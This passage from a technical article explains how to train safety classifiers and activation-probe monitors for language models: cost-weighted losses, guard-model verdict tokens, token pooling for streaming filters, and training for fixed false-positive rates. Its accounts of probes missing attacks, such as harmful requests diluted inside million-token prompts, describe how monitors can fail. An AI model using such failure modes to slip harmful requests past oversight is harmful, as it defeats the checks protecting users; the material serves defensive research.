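If a miss is as bad as 100 false flags, α is 1/101, or about 1%. The most direct way to train for this is to multiply the loss of every harmful text by C₁ and that of every harmless text by C₀. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) proves that weighting a consistent loss this way makes it consistent for classification error with the same weights, with logit 0 now corresponding to η = α instead of η = 1/2.

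The proof rests on a short calculation. The weighted average loss, C₁ηφ(z) + C₀(1 − η)φ(−z), equals a positive number times the ordinary average loss for a different share of harmful texts,

η′ = C₁η/(C₁η + C₀(1 − η))

Training with weights is equivalent to training without them on data where the ratio of harmful to harmless texts is multiplied by C₁/C₀. The new share η′ is 1/2 exactly when η = α, so minimizing a consistent loss puts the decision boundary there.

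For the logistic loss, the ideal logit becomes

z = ln(η/(1 − η)) + ln(C₁/C₀)

so the weights add the same constant to every logit. With a cost ratio of 100 the constant is 4.6. Texts that are harmful 5% of the time move from −2.9 to +1.7, and a threshold of 0 now flags them. Their sigmoid score is 0.84, which is obviously not the probability that they are harmful, and anyone who wants that probability has to subtract the constant again.

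An unweighted classifier with its threshold at −4.6 would make the same decisions. In the ideal case, then, a developer can get the effect of weighting the logistic loss by moving the threshold, without retraining. With the hinge loss, the weights have to be right before training, because the ideal scores show only which side of the implied threshold η is on. Weights can also matter under any loss for a restricted model such as a probe, since they determine which texts it fits well when it can't fit them all.

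For convex losses, Scott gives a test that reveals the implied threshold of any weighting. Let s₁ be the steepness at logit 0 of the loss for harmful texts and s₀ that of the loss for harmless ones. If the harmful loss falls and the harmless loss rises as z passes 0, the loss is consistent for

α = s₀/(s₀ + s₁)

and for no other value. This is useful when someone has altered the loss for one class only. A well-known variation demands a different margin from each class, replacing φ(−z) for harmless texts with φ(−gz). With g = 2 this doubles s₀ and raises the implied threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. Dividing the altered loss by g restores the steepness, and Scott shows that this is the only correction that keeps a convex loss consistent at the intended cost ratio. The correction fails for the sigmoid loss, which isn't convex. With g = 2 and the division in place, its implied threshold is about 0.376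 instead of 0.5.

#### Weights chosen to balance the classes

Developers also often choose weights to make both classes count equally. If only 1% of the training texts are harmful, they give each harmful text 99 times the weight of a harmless one. Scott repeats Steinwart's warning that there is no reason why weights that work well on unbalanced data should match how bad each kind of error actually is.

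For a safety classifier the mismatch can be very large. If the classes are balanced, by weighting or by the choice of training texts, the ideal logistic logit is ln(f₁/f₀), the logarithm of how many times more common such a text is among harmful texts than among harmless ones. The best threshold in deployment is where f₁/f₀ equals r, the cost-weighted ratio from the earlier examples, so the logit threshold should be ln(r). For r = 100, this is 4.6, which corresponds to a sigmoid score of 0.99.

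Leaving the threshold at the default score of 0.5 is equivalent to assuming r = 1. For the two bell curves in the earlier best-threshold example, that choice flags 16% of harmless traffic instead of 0.05%. Balancing the classes can help training by giving rare harmful texts more influence, but the resulting score of 0.5 doesn't reflect how serious each kind of error is in deployment. Even ln(r) is only a starting point, because it is the right threshold only if the training texts in each class resemble real traffic.

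### Guard models that write their verdict

Many guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" and have no separate output for the logit. Developers fine-tune them with the usual next-token cross-entropy loss. For the verdict token, this is the logistic loss again, plus a term that soon becomes unimportant.

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let the logits of the two verdict tokens be z_unsafe and z_safe, and their probabilities P_unsafe and P_safe. Taking only these two tokens into account, the probability of "unsafe" is

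P_unsafe/(P_unsafe + P_safe) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

The difference z = z_unsafe − z_safe is therefore the classifier's logit, with a margin m defined as before. The loss on the correct verdict token splits into two parts:

−ln P_correct = ln(1 + e^(−m)) − ln(P_unsafe + P_safe)

The first part is the logistic loss. The second trains the model to answer with one of the two words, and it approaches 0 once the model has learned the format. Everything above about the logistic loss then applies to the verdict, including its sensitivity to wrong labels and the constant that class weights add to the logit. A developer who reads the two token logits can set a threshold on their difference. Taking the more probable word is equivalent to setting that threshold to 0.

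This equivalence can fail in two ways when the model also writes a harm category or an explanation. First, the loss usually averages over all the tokens of the answer, so the verdict gets only a tenth of the weight in a ten-token answer and even less in a longer one. Second, if the explanation comes before the verdict, the verdict logits depend on the explanation, and two runs on the same text can give different scores.

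### Matching the loss to the situation

The logistic loss is the sensible default, and the other losses need a specific reason.

| Situation | Loss | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold to be set or changed later | Logistic | Recheck the labels of texts with very high losses |
| Guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" | Token cross-entropy | Keep long answers from diluting the verdict |
| Linear probe, one decision with known costs | Hinge with cost weights | New costs require new training |
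| Many labels wrong at random | Sigmoid | Try several starting points, and watch recall on hard cases |
| Easy harmless texts dominate training | Focal | Correct the scores before reading them as probabilities |

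## Training on long texts that carry one label

The losses above assume one logit per text. A streaming filter, which can stop an answer while the language model is still writing it, needs a logit after every token. If z_j is the logit after token j, the filter blocks as soon as any z_j exceeds t, so its decision on a whole text of n tokens is

step(max(z_1, …, z_n) − t)

The maximum over token scores is the second operation in the decision that complicates training. Unlike the step, it has a derivative that training can use, but that derivative is 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for every other token. The labels also make training harder because they usually cover the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with 2,000 harmless tokens, and its label doesn't mark where the harm starts. The developer has to choose how one label should influence thousands of token scores.

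### How pooling spreads the gradient

Pooling combines the token logits into a single logit for the text, which then goes into the cross-entropy loss. The two simplest rules take the mean and the maximum. Softmax pooling takes a weighted mean S, in which higher logits count for more:

s_j = e^(z_j/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_n/T))

S = s_1·z_1 + … + s_n·z_n

The temperature T sets how uneven the weights s_j are. A very high T gives the plain mean, and a T near 0 gives the maximum. The derivative of the pooled logit with respect to z_j is 1/n for the mean and s_j(1 + (z_j − S)/T) for softmax pooling. For a text with four tokens and logits −3, −2, 1 and 4, the rules give these results:

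| Pooling rule | Pooled logit | Derivative for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Softmax, T = 5 | 1.53 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.23, 0.71 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 3.84 | −0.01, −0.01, −0.09, 1.10 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

With mean pooling, training on a text labeled harmful raises the scores of its harmless opening as strongly as those of its harmful passage. If ten tokens out of 1,000 are harmful, 99% of the gradient goes to harmless tokens. Training on harmless texts with similar openings lowers those scores again, but only if the training set has enough of them.

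When a text's score is the maximum of its token scores, the whole gradient goes to one token, which may be the wrong one. Early in training the scores are close to random, so the highest-scoring token of a harmful exchange may be part of the greeting. Training then raises that token's score, which makes it more likely to stay the highest.

Softmax pooling lies in between. At T = 1, however, the derivative for the token at logit 1 is negative, so raising that token's score slightly lowers the pooled logit. This happens because the token takes weight from the one at logit 4, which lowers the pooled logit more than the token's higher score raises it.

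The pooled logit S never exceeds the maximum and is never more than T·ln(n) below it. The gap is largest when all the other tokens score equally far below the highest one, and at T = 1 it can reach about 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 10.4 for 900,000. A temperature at which softmax pooling approximates the maximum well on short texts may therefore work poorly on long ones.

### A loss that weights each token

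Cunningham and colleagues train a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe makes a separate prediction at every token, and they apply the softmax weights to the cross-entropy loss at each token.

The first is smoothing, which replaces each logit with the average of the logits at that token and the 15 before it. A single token that scores 16 points above its neighbours then raises the average by only one point, so an isolated spike seldom causes a flag. Training skips the first 15 positions, where the window is not yet full, and a text shorter than 16 tokens gets one prediction from the average of all its logits.

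The second change multiplies the cross-entropy at each position by the softmax weight of that position's smoothed logit, with T = 1, and adds up the results. If the four logits above are already smoothed, the calculation is as follows.

| Logit | Softmax weight | Cross-entropy if harmful | Cross-entropy if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.002 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
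| 4 | 0.950 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Softmax-weighted sum | | 0.04 | 3.9 |
| Equally weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With softmax weights, the loss is almost 0 if the exchange is harmful, because one confident position is enough. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the loss comes from the position that would have caused the false alarm. This matches how the filter works, since a single flag stops the answer. At each position, the cross-entropy for a harmless label exceeds the one for a harmful label by the logit z, so the two total losses differ by the weighted mean of the logits. That mean is 3.84 with softmax weights and 0 with equal weights, so equal weights give the same loss for both labels.

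#### The shared harmless opening

Cunningham and colleagues justify the weighting with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. One later turns harmful and is labeled harmful, while the other stays harmless. A language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the probe receives the same inputs during both openings and must give the same scores. If the two kinds of exchange are equally common, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the probe scores every token of the opening 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

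Softmax weighting removes this pressure. A low score on the opening is correct for B, and it adds almost nothing to the loss in A because the later, higher-scoring tokens get nearly all the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless in both exchanges. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because a confident and correct "harmless" score early in A would get a large weight. In the four-token example, taking the softmax over absolute values raises the harmful-label loss from 0.04 to 0.93.

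Cunningham and colleagues describe the weight on tokens with negative logits as negligible, but this depends on the rest of the text because the weights always add up to 1. At the start of training, when all logits are near 0, the weights are nearly equal and the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. The weight also depends on length. If ten harmful tokens each score 4 and each token in the opening scores −3, an opening of 1,000 tokens gets 8% of the weight, but one of 20,000 tokens gets 65%. Training can fix this by pushing the scores further apart, and if the opening tokens scored −8, the longer opening would get about 1%.

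The result also depends on whether the training program treats the weights as constants or differentiates through them. Write ℓ_j for the cross-entropy at position j, ℓ′_j for its slope and L for the weighted sum. Differentiating through the weights gives

∂L/∂z_j = s_j · (ℓ′_j + (ℓ_j − L)/T)

and treating them as constants leaves only the first term in the brackets. For a harmful label, the second term makes training lower the scores at −3 and −2 slightly, which helps to keep a harmless opening harmless. For a harmless label, it makes training raise the score at 1, because that moves weight away from the costly token at 4. The second effect is unwanted but small, with a derivative of −0.09 against +1.07 for the token at 4, and it fades as the highest score falls.

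### The ablation

To measure how much each change matters, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with both changes, with each one alone and with neither. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed exchanges to the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so no probe could score better by flagging more ordinary conversations. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer.

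Either change alone reduced the probe's attack success rate, and the two together reduced it furthest, to about 1.4%. Cunningham and colleagues note that their grading may understate the success rate. The matched threshold equalises false alarms only on ordinary chats. At the same false-alarm rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate language-model classifiers did.

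An appendix tests two losses that imitate the filter more directly, both from Anthropic's earlier *Constitutional Classifiers*. The cumulative maximum uses the highest score so far as the prediction at each position, so the prediction can never fall. Its gradient reaches only the highest-scoring position, which Cunningham and colleagues say can make it hard to optimise. The annealed version starts with the ordinary token scores and shifts linearly to the cumulative maximum during training. Both did worse than smoothing with softmax weights, although the cumulative maximum is the closest match to how the filter decides.

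Performance improved as the smoothing window grew to about 16 tokens and declined with much longer windows. The decline is plausible because a long window dilutes a short harmful passage.

### Pooling when the whole context matters

Softmax pooling of the logits themselves had already appeared in probes that give one verdict per text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules on activations from the middle of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes interactions, a broader category than harmful ones. In these interactions, such as requests for medical advice, the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

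| Probe | How it gets one score from a text |
|---|---|
| Mean | averages the token scores |
| Maximum | takes the highest token score |
| Last token | uses only the final token |
| Maximum of rolling means | averages every run of 40 tokens and takes the highest average |
| Softmax | weights the scores by their own softmax, with T = 5 |
| Attention | learns one set of numbers for the scores and another for the softmax weights |

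The attention probe can learn to give a token a large weight and a low score, which softmax pooling cannot do. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave the largest weights to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on synthetic texts of roughly 20 to 200 words and tested them on six other data sets, mostly of human-written text. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences among them, and the last-token probe consistently did badly. The two maximum probes did almost as well as the best probes on one set of medical dialogues but were less reliable elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while a maximum probe's score depends only on the most alarming token or passage. The mean probe was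 the strongest when training data were scarce.

Even their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Hand-written tests of the attention probe also revealed the two errors that pooling has to balance. The word "emergency" in a harmless question about emergency exits caused a false alarm, and placing a high-stakes request inside a low-stakes one could lower its score.

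### Prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues built probes to screen for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini, which accepts about a million tokens. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only. To test them on long prompts, they combined short requests with public code repositories, placing each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

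Kramár and colleagues modified an attention probe that first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. Several "heads" then pool the tokens separately, each with its own attention weights and scores, and the probe adds up the results. Their first variant, MultiMax, drops the attention weights and takes the highest token score in each head. Their second, the rolling attention probe, computes the attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest.

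| Pooling in training | Pooling at inference | FPR, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | same | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | same | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, long prompts included | same | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Rolling attention | same | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | same | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Mean, linear probe | maximum of exponential averages | 13.6% | 1.7% |
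| Attention | MultiMax | 44.0% | 0.0% |

A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, for comparison, had an FPR of 0.7% and missed 6.1% of the attacks.

Kramár and colleagues' attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks. These results contradict their claim that softmax attention "overtriggers" on long inputs. They fit much better with their other explanation, that a small harmful passage becomes diluted in a long prompt. Suppose each token in a 100-token harmful request has an attention score 5 points higher than every other token in the prompt. The request receives 94% of the attention weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt, where the surrounding code determines the probe's score.

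Extra harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag 0.1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. The actual false-alarm rate grows more slowly with length, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but it still grows. The rolling design limits both problems, because dilution can occur only within ten tokens and a single odd token has to outweigh its neighbours to cause a false alarm.

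Including long prompts in training also solved the problem for ordinary attention, but training took 22 times the resources because the activations of long prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory together. The rolling probe did nearly as well without those extra resources. The problem may not arise when the test texts resemble the training texts. On a dozen public classification data sets of that kind, Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention pooling was the best method or close to it.

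They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at a form of MultiMax without being given one. Its final design had an FPR of 1.7% and missed 4.8% of attacks on the long prompts. Because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates, its result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short texts than the rolling probe's.

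None of these designs is too slow for streaming. For attention pooling, the program keeps a running average A and a running total Z for each head. When a token arrives with attention score q and value v, it adds e^q to Z and then updates

A ← A + (e^q/Z)(v − A)

It can then discard the token's activations. The rolling version also has to store the last ten tokens' scores and the highest average so far.

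### Smooth training and hard inference

Several of these systems train with one rule and decide with another. Cunningham and colleagues train on a softmax-weighted sum of losses and block on the first score above the threshold. They also smooth differently in the two phases. Training uses the 16-token average, while inference uses an exponential average,

e_j = αz_j + (1 − α)e_(j−1)

which needs only one stored number. They report no experiments with the exponential average in training.

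A single token that scores h points above its neighbours raises a 16-token average by h/16 and the exponential average by αh. Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5 for a linear probe trained with mean pooling, so such a token raised the average eight times as much as it would have in a 16-token window. This may partly explain the probe's 13.6% FPR on long prompts.

The clearest case for using the same rule in training and evaluation is the attention-trained probe that Kramár and colleagues evaluated with MultiMax. During training, a token with a high value had little effect on the probe's score if its attention weight was low. MultiMax ignores attention weights, so any such value can cause a false positive. The false positive rate on long prompts was 44.0%, compared with 7.8% for the probe trained with MultiMax.

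But part of this difference comes from the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short texts. An earlier version of their comparison gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they have in the final version, which favours higher thresholds. With the earlier weights, the mismatched probe had an FPR of only 3.8% on long prompts and missed 2.2% of attacks. The matched probe, trained with MultiMax, had an FPR of 3.3% and missed 3.9%, so matching made little difference on long prompts. It still mattered on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, where the mismatched probe flagged 24.6% and the matched one 3.3%. Judging by the percentages, this test probably had only about 61 conversations.

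Using the same aggregation method in training and inference also does not guarantee a low FPR on long prompts. A 20-head probe that used MultiMax in both phases flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts with the final weights and 23% with the earlier ones. Switching the rolling probe to MultiMax at inference did little harm when it had ten heads, but with 20 heads the switch raised its FPR on long prompts from 1.0% to 6.5%. Results with MultiMax at inference varied widely across the 100 training runs for each design, so small differences between these figures mean little.

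Training with a smooth rule is therefore defensible even when the filter uses a hard maximum, because the maximum gives so few tokens a gradient. But the developer should compute the threshold from scores produced by the exact inference rule, including its smoothing, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they set their probes to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A threshold set this way corrects for any shift that affects all texts equally, but not for one that grows with length, so the texts used to set it need to be as long as those the filter will screen.

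## Training for a fixed false-positive rate or precision

A deployed filter runs at one operating point, such as a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, but cross-entropy falls when scores improve anywhere in their range. Suppose 99,800 of 100,000 harmless training texts have a logit of −4 and the other 200 have a logit of 3. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the threshold has to be at least 3. If training moves the logits of −4 to −5 and the logits of 3 to 5, the total cross-entropy of the harmless texts falls by 31%. But the threshold now has to be at least 5, so the filter misses every harmful text that scores between 3 and 5.

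Real classifiers can also become more accurate overall while performing worse at the operating point. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improves accuracy in safety detection but can reduce recall at critical operating points. Developers can't simply accept more false positives to recover that recall. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local linguistic contexts, reports from field deployment that false positives can make a product much worse to use and more expensive to maintain.

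Developers can instead train for the operating point directly. This requires a version of the error rates that has a gradient.

### Soft counts and soft F1

The usual method replaces each flag with the smoothed step σ(a(z − t)), so that a text near the threshold counts as partly flagged. With N₁ harmful and N₀ harmless texts, the soft counts are

TP = sum of σ(a(z − t)) over the harmful texts

FP = sum of σ(a(z − t)) over the harmless texts

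The other measures are calculated from these two. The soft TPR is TP/N₁, the soft FPR is FP/N₀, the soft precision is TP/(TP + FP), and the soft F1 is 2TP/(TP + FP + N₁). *Bridging the Gap* (2020) proposes training networks on F1 and similar measures in this way, and *sigmoidF1* (2021) does the same for classifiers that can assign several labels to one input.

For the five texts from the first section, with t = 1.0, the results are:

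| | TP | FP | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real step | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed, a = 10 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Smoothed, a = 1 | 1.27 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Training on soft F1 is a form of class weighting. If F is the current soft F1, a small increase in a harmful text's soft flag raises F in proportion to 2 − F, and the same increase in a harmless text's flag lowers F in proportion to F. At F = 0.59, a harmful text therefore has 2.4 times the weight of an equally borderline harmless one. This ratio approaches 1 as the classifier improves.

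### How steep the step should be

Choosing the slope involves the trade-off from the first section. A gentle slope makes the loss measure the wrong quantity, but a steep one leaves almost every text without a gradient. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (Patel, Tolias and Matas, 2024) describes the same trade-off for image search.

The harmless logits again follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 3.09 gives a true FPR of 0.1%. The last column below shows how many texts receive at least a tenth of the largest possible gradient.

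| Slope a | Soft FPR | Harmless texts with a useful gradient, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 708 |
| 5 | 0.19% | 9 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.25 |

At a = 1, the soft FPR is 64 times the true FPR. About 88% of it comes from texts with logits below 2, which the filter already lets through, so training mostly adjusts the scores of texts that don't cause false alarms. At a = 100, the soft FPR is accurate, but a batch of 1,000 harmless texts usually contains none with a useful gradient.

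The effect of the slope a depends on the spread of the scores. Doubling every logit and the threshold has the same effect as doubling a, so if the logits grow during training, the step becomes steeper and its gradient can shrink even though a never changes.

A common compromise is to start with a gentle slope and steepen it during training. For example, multiplying a by 1.26 after each epoch raises it from 1 to 10 in ten epochs. The early epochs put the texts in roughly the right order, and the later ones concentrate on those near the threshold. The increase should stop while each batch still contains several borderline texts. In the example above, a batch would need about 3,400 texts to include ten borderline harmless ones at a = 10.

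A simpler option is to try several fixed slopes and keep the one that performs best on validation data. Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*, did this for image classifiers, with slopes from 0.001 to 1. Such gentle slopes would badly misstate the FPR, but Kumar and colleagues used them only to compute gradients and set the threshold with the real step function, which reduces the trade-off.

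### Maximum recall at a required precision

Eban, Schain and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives*, use hinge losses instead of a smoothed step. Their method finds the highest recall that still meets a required precision P. Using real counts, the requirement is TP/(TP + FP) ≥ P, which rearranges to

(1 − P) · TP ≥ P · FP

At P = 0.9 this means TP ≥ 9·FP, so every false positive has to be paid for by nine true positives.

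The hinge loss, measured from the threshold t, is never below the zero-one loss. Let L₁ be its sum over the harmful texts and L₀ its sum over the harmless ones. There are then at most L₁ misses and at most L₀ false positives, so

TP ≥ N₁ − L₁ and FP ≤ L₀

Substituting these bounds gives a stricter requirement, which guarantees the real one on the training data:

L₁ + P/(1 − P) · L₀ ≤ N₁

Maximising the lower bound on recall means minimising L₁ subject to this limit. Eban and colleagues handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price for exceeding it that can't go below 0:

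(1 + λ) · L₁ + λ · P/(1 − P) · L₀ − λN₁

Each training step lowers this expression by changing the weights and the threshold, then raises it by changing λ. While the classifier exceeds the limit, λ grows, which increases the penalty for false positives, and λ shrinks once the classifier is within the limit.

For any fixed λ, this is the hinge loss with class weights. At P = 0.9 and λ = 1, a harmless text has 4.5 times the weight of a harmful one, and the ratio approaches nine as λ grows. The method searches for the class weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

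The bounds can be very loose. Suppose the required precision is 90%, and a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful texts by a comfortable distance and misses the other 100 by one point each. L₁ is then 200, which limits L₀ to about 89. If each false positive scores two points above the threshold, it adds 3 to L₀, so the bounds allow only 29 false positives, while the actual requirement allows 100. The classifier ends up with 97% precision and probably has lower recall than it could have had at 90%.

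*Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (Mackey, Luo and Eban, 2018) points out this looseness and adds that the method guarantees the required precision only if training runs until the weights and λ settle. Developers usually stop training a neural network before then.

#### What the experiments measured

Eban and colleagues tested their method on image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes, they trained the same network with different losses. The gains below are in percentage points.

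| Measure | Gain over softmax cross-entropy | Gain over a pairwise ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Precision at 95% recall | 24.1 | 0.8 |
| Recall at 70% precision | 12.7 | −0.2 |
| Recall at 95% precision | 36.6 | 1.9 |

Judging by the second column, targeting an operating point contributed little to the large gains in the first. The pairwise loss, which trains for AUROC and so targets no particular operating point, did almost as well. The gains are probably so large because softmax cross-entropy compares the ten classes within one image, while these measures compare the scores of different images for one class. A safety classifier with a single logit doesn't have this problem, so its gains will probably be smaller.

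The gains were smaller in the larger tests. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 82.2% to 83.3%, while accuracy fell by 0.4%. The test most relevant to safety used an internal Google collection of 300 million images with about 20,000 labels. The area rose from 42% with a logistic loss to 48%, after both models trained for the same extra time.

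### Fewest misses under an FPR cap

A developer who has a false-alarm budget wants the fewest misses with an FPR of at most some cap c. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. The multiplier method applies here too, with the objective

(1 − TPR) + λ(FPR − c)

For a fixed λ, the ideal classifier applies the f₁/f₀ test from the first section, with λ in place of r. For that section's two bell curves, a cap of 0.1% corresponds to a λ of about 65. Relaxing the cap to 0.11% would raise the TPR from 13.8% to about 14.4%.

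Mackey and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, training can reach the Neyman–Pearson solution by reweighting the two classes. The right weights are hard to find because nobody knows λ in advance.

#### A threshold that follows the weights

Kumar and colleagues do without λ. They treat the threshold as a function of the network's weights, defined by the condition that the FPR stays at the cap. If a change in the weights raises the scores of borderline harmless texts, the threshold has to rise with them. The implicit function theorem from calculus says by how much. For the soft FPR and a weight w, it gives

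dt/dw = weighted average of ∂z/∂w over the harmless texts

where the weight of each text is σ′(a(z − t)), so only texts near the threshold matter. The derivative of the soft TPR is then

(a/N₁) · sum over harmful texts of σ′(a(z − t)) · (∂z/∂w − dt/dw)

Training therefore raises the scores of borderline harmful texts relative to those of borderline harmless ones. Raising every score equally has no effect because the threshold rises by the same amount.

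The formula for dt/dw is only accurate for small changes, so errors build up. In tests on photographs of faces, Kumar and colleagues corrected the threshold after every 1,000 batches, using the real FPR on the next ten batches of 512 images. They compared their method with cross-entropy and with an improved multiplier method, which adjusts λ using the real rates. The table gives the share of positives missed, averaged over six attributes such as "smiling" and "black hair".

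| FPR | Cross-entropy | Multiplier | Threshold as a function of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 47.9% | 44.6% |
| 2% | 39.6% | 36.3% | 34.4% |
| 5% | 24.4% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their method helps most at low FPRs. This is true in absolute terms, since the method lowers the miss rate by 5.7 percentage points at an FPR of 1% and by 2.6 points at 10%. But as a share of the misses, the improvement is smaller at an FPR of 1% (11%) than at 10% (18%). The lowest FPR they tested, 1%, is ten times the FPR at which Cunningham and colleagues set their probes.

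#### A differentiable quantile

The threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is the 99.9th percentile of the harmless scores. Mackey and colleagues put a quantile of this kind into the loss, so that the loss compares each score with a threshold that changes as the network trains. They used a quantile of the positive scores to meet a required recall, but the idea works equally well for an FPR cap.

The simplest quantile sets the threshold to the score of a single text, which makes training erratic. That score is subtracted from every harmful text's score, so with 1,000 harmful texts, its gradient is as large as all of theirs combined, in the opposite direction. A small change in the weights can make another text's score the threshold and shift this entire gradient to that text.

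Mackey and colleagues therefore use a soft quantile, a weighted average of the sorted scores that gives the most weight to those near the desired rank. A width h, measured as a share of the ranking, controls how far from that rank the average extends. Two of their tests used widths of 0.05 and 0.08, but these widths would be far too large for a safety filter. For the bell curve of harmless logits, a soft 99.9th percentile with h = 0.05 is about 1.9 instead of 3.09, even after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. That threshold would give an FPR of about 3%. The width has to be well below the FPR cap, so the average covers very few texts unless the sample of harmless texts is large.

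Related methods train classifiers that output a set of possible labels. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Park and Simeone, 2023), the training loss includes a smooth estimate of how large those sets will be after a later step fixes the threshold.

### Training on part of the ROC curve

A developer who doesn't yet know the exact FPR cap can train for a range of caps by maximizing the partial AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve up to some FPR β. One method pairs each harmful text with the harmless texts whose scores are in the top fraction β of all harmless texts, and applies a surrogate loss to the difference between the two scores. Lower-scoring harmless texts are left out because they can't cause false alarms when the FPR is at most β. Alternatively, the developer can choose several FPR targets between 0 and β and average the soft TPR over them.

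Kumar and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the second approach, using ten targets. On satellite images with β = 5%, the partial AUC, rescaled to 0–100, was 65.8 for cross-entropy, 66.2 for the multiplier method and 68.5 for their own method. On the faces with the same β, it was 74.7 for cross-entropy, 72.8 for the multiplier method and 76.8 for theirs. Direct training can therefore do worse than cross-entropy when the optimisation goes badly.

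### When good probabilities are enough

There is a strong argument that training for a fixed false-positive rate or precision should be unnecessary. In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied measures that are ratios of weighted sums of the four outcome counts, including accuracy, F1 and precision. They proved that the best classifier for any such measure compares the probability of harm η with a threshold. Changing the measure changes the threshold but not the probabilities.

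F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged texts and the number of harmful texts. Suppose a classifier has the highest possible F1, F. If it also flagged another small group of texts, a share η of which is harmful, each text would add 2η to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 would rise only if 2η were above F. The best classifier therefore flags texts with η above F/2. If the best F1 is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3.

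*Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) extends the result to other measures that improve as the classifier gets more decisions right. It also holds for the two constrained goals above. Under an FPR cap, f₁/f₀ rises with η, so a threshold on one is a threshold on the other. For maximum recall at a required precision P, the multiplier argument gives the rule

flag if η > λP/(1 + λ)

This threshold is always below P because precision is measured over all the flagged texts together, so the most clearly harmful ones offset the doubtful ones.

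Koyejo and colleagues derive a procedure from their theorem. A developer estimates η with logistic regression on one part of the data, then picks the threshold that maximises the measure on another part. As the data grows, the classifier's value on the measure converges to the best possible value, provided the estimates of η approach the true η. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) adds that the convergence can be fast under mild regularity conditions.

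In their experiments, Koyejo and colleagues compared this procedure with retraining under many different class weights and keeping the best result.

| F1 on | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold chosen afterwards | Retrained with class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Web pages | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| News topics, including very rare ones | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

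On these four data sets, choosing a threshold afterwards did at least as well as retraining, and on the scenes it did much better. Retraining was slightly ahead in some other comparisons, such as news topics with at least 50 positive articles, where its F1 was 0.856, compared with 0.851 for choosing a threshold afterwards. When the very rare news topics were included, both methods did slightly worse than the default threshold. Some of these topics had only a handful of articles, too few to choose a threshold reliably.

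### Where direct training can still help

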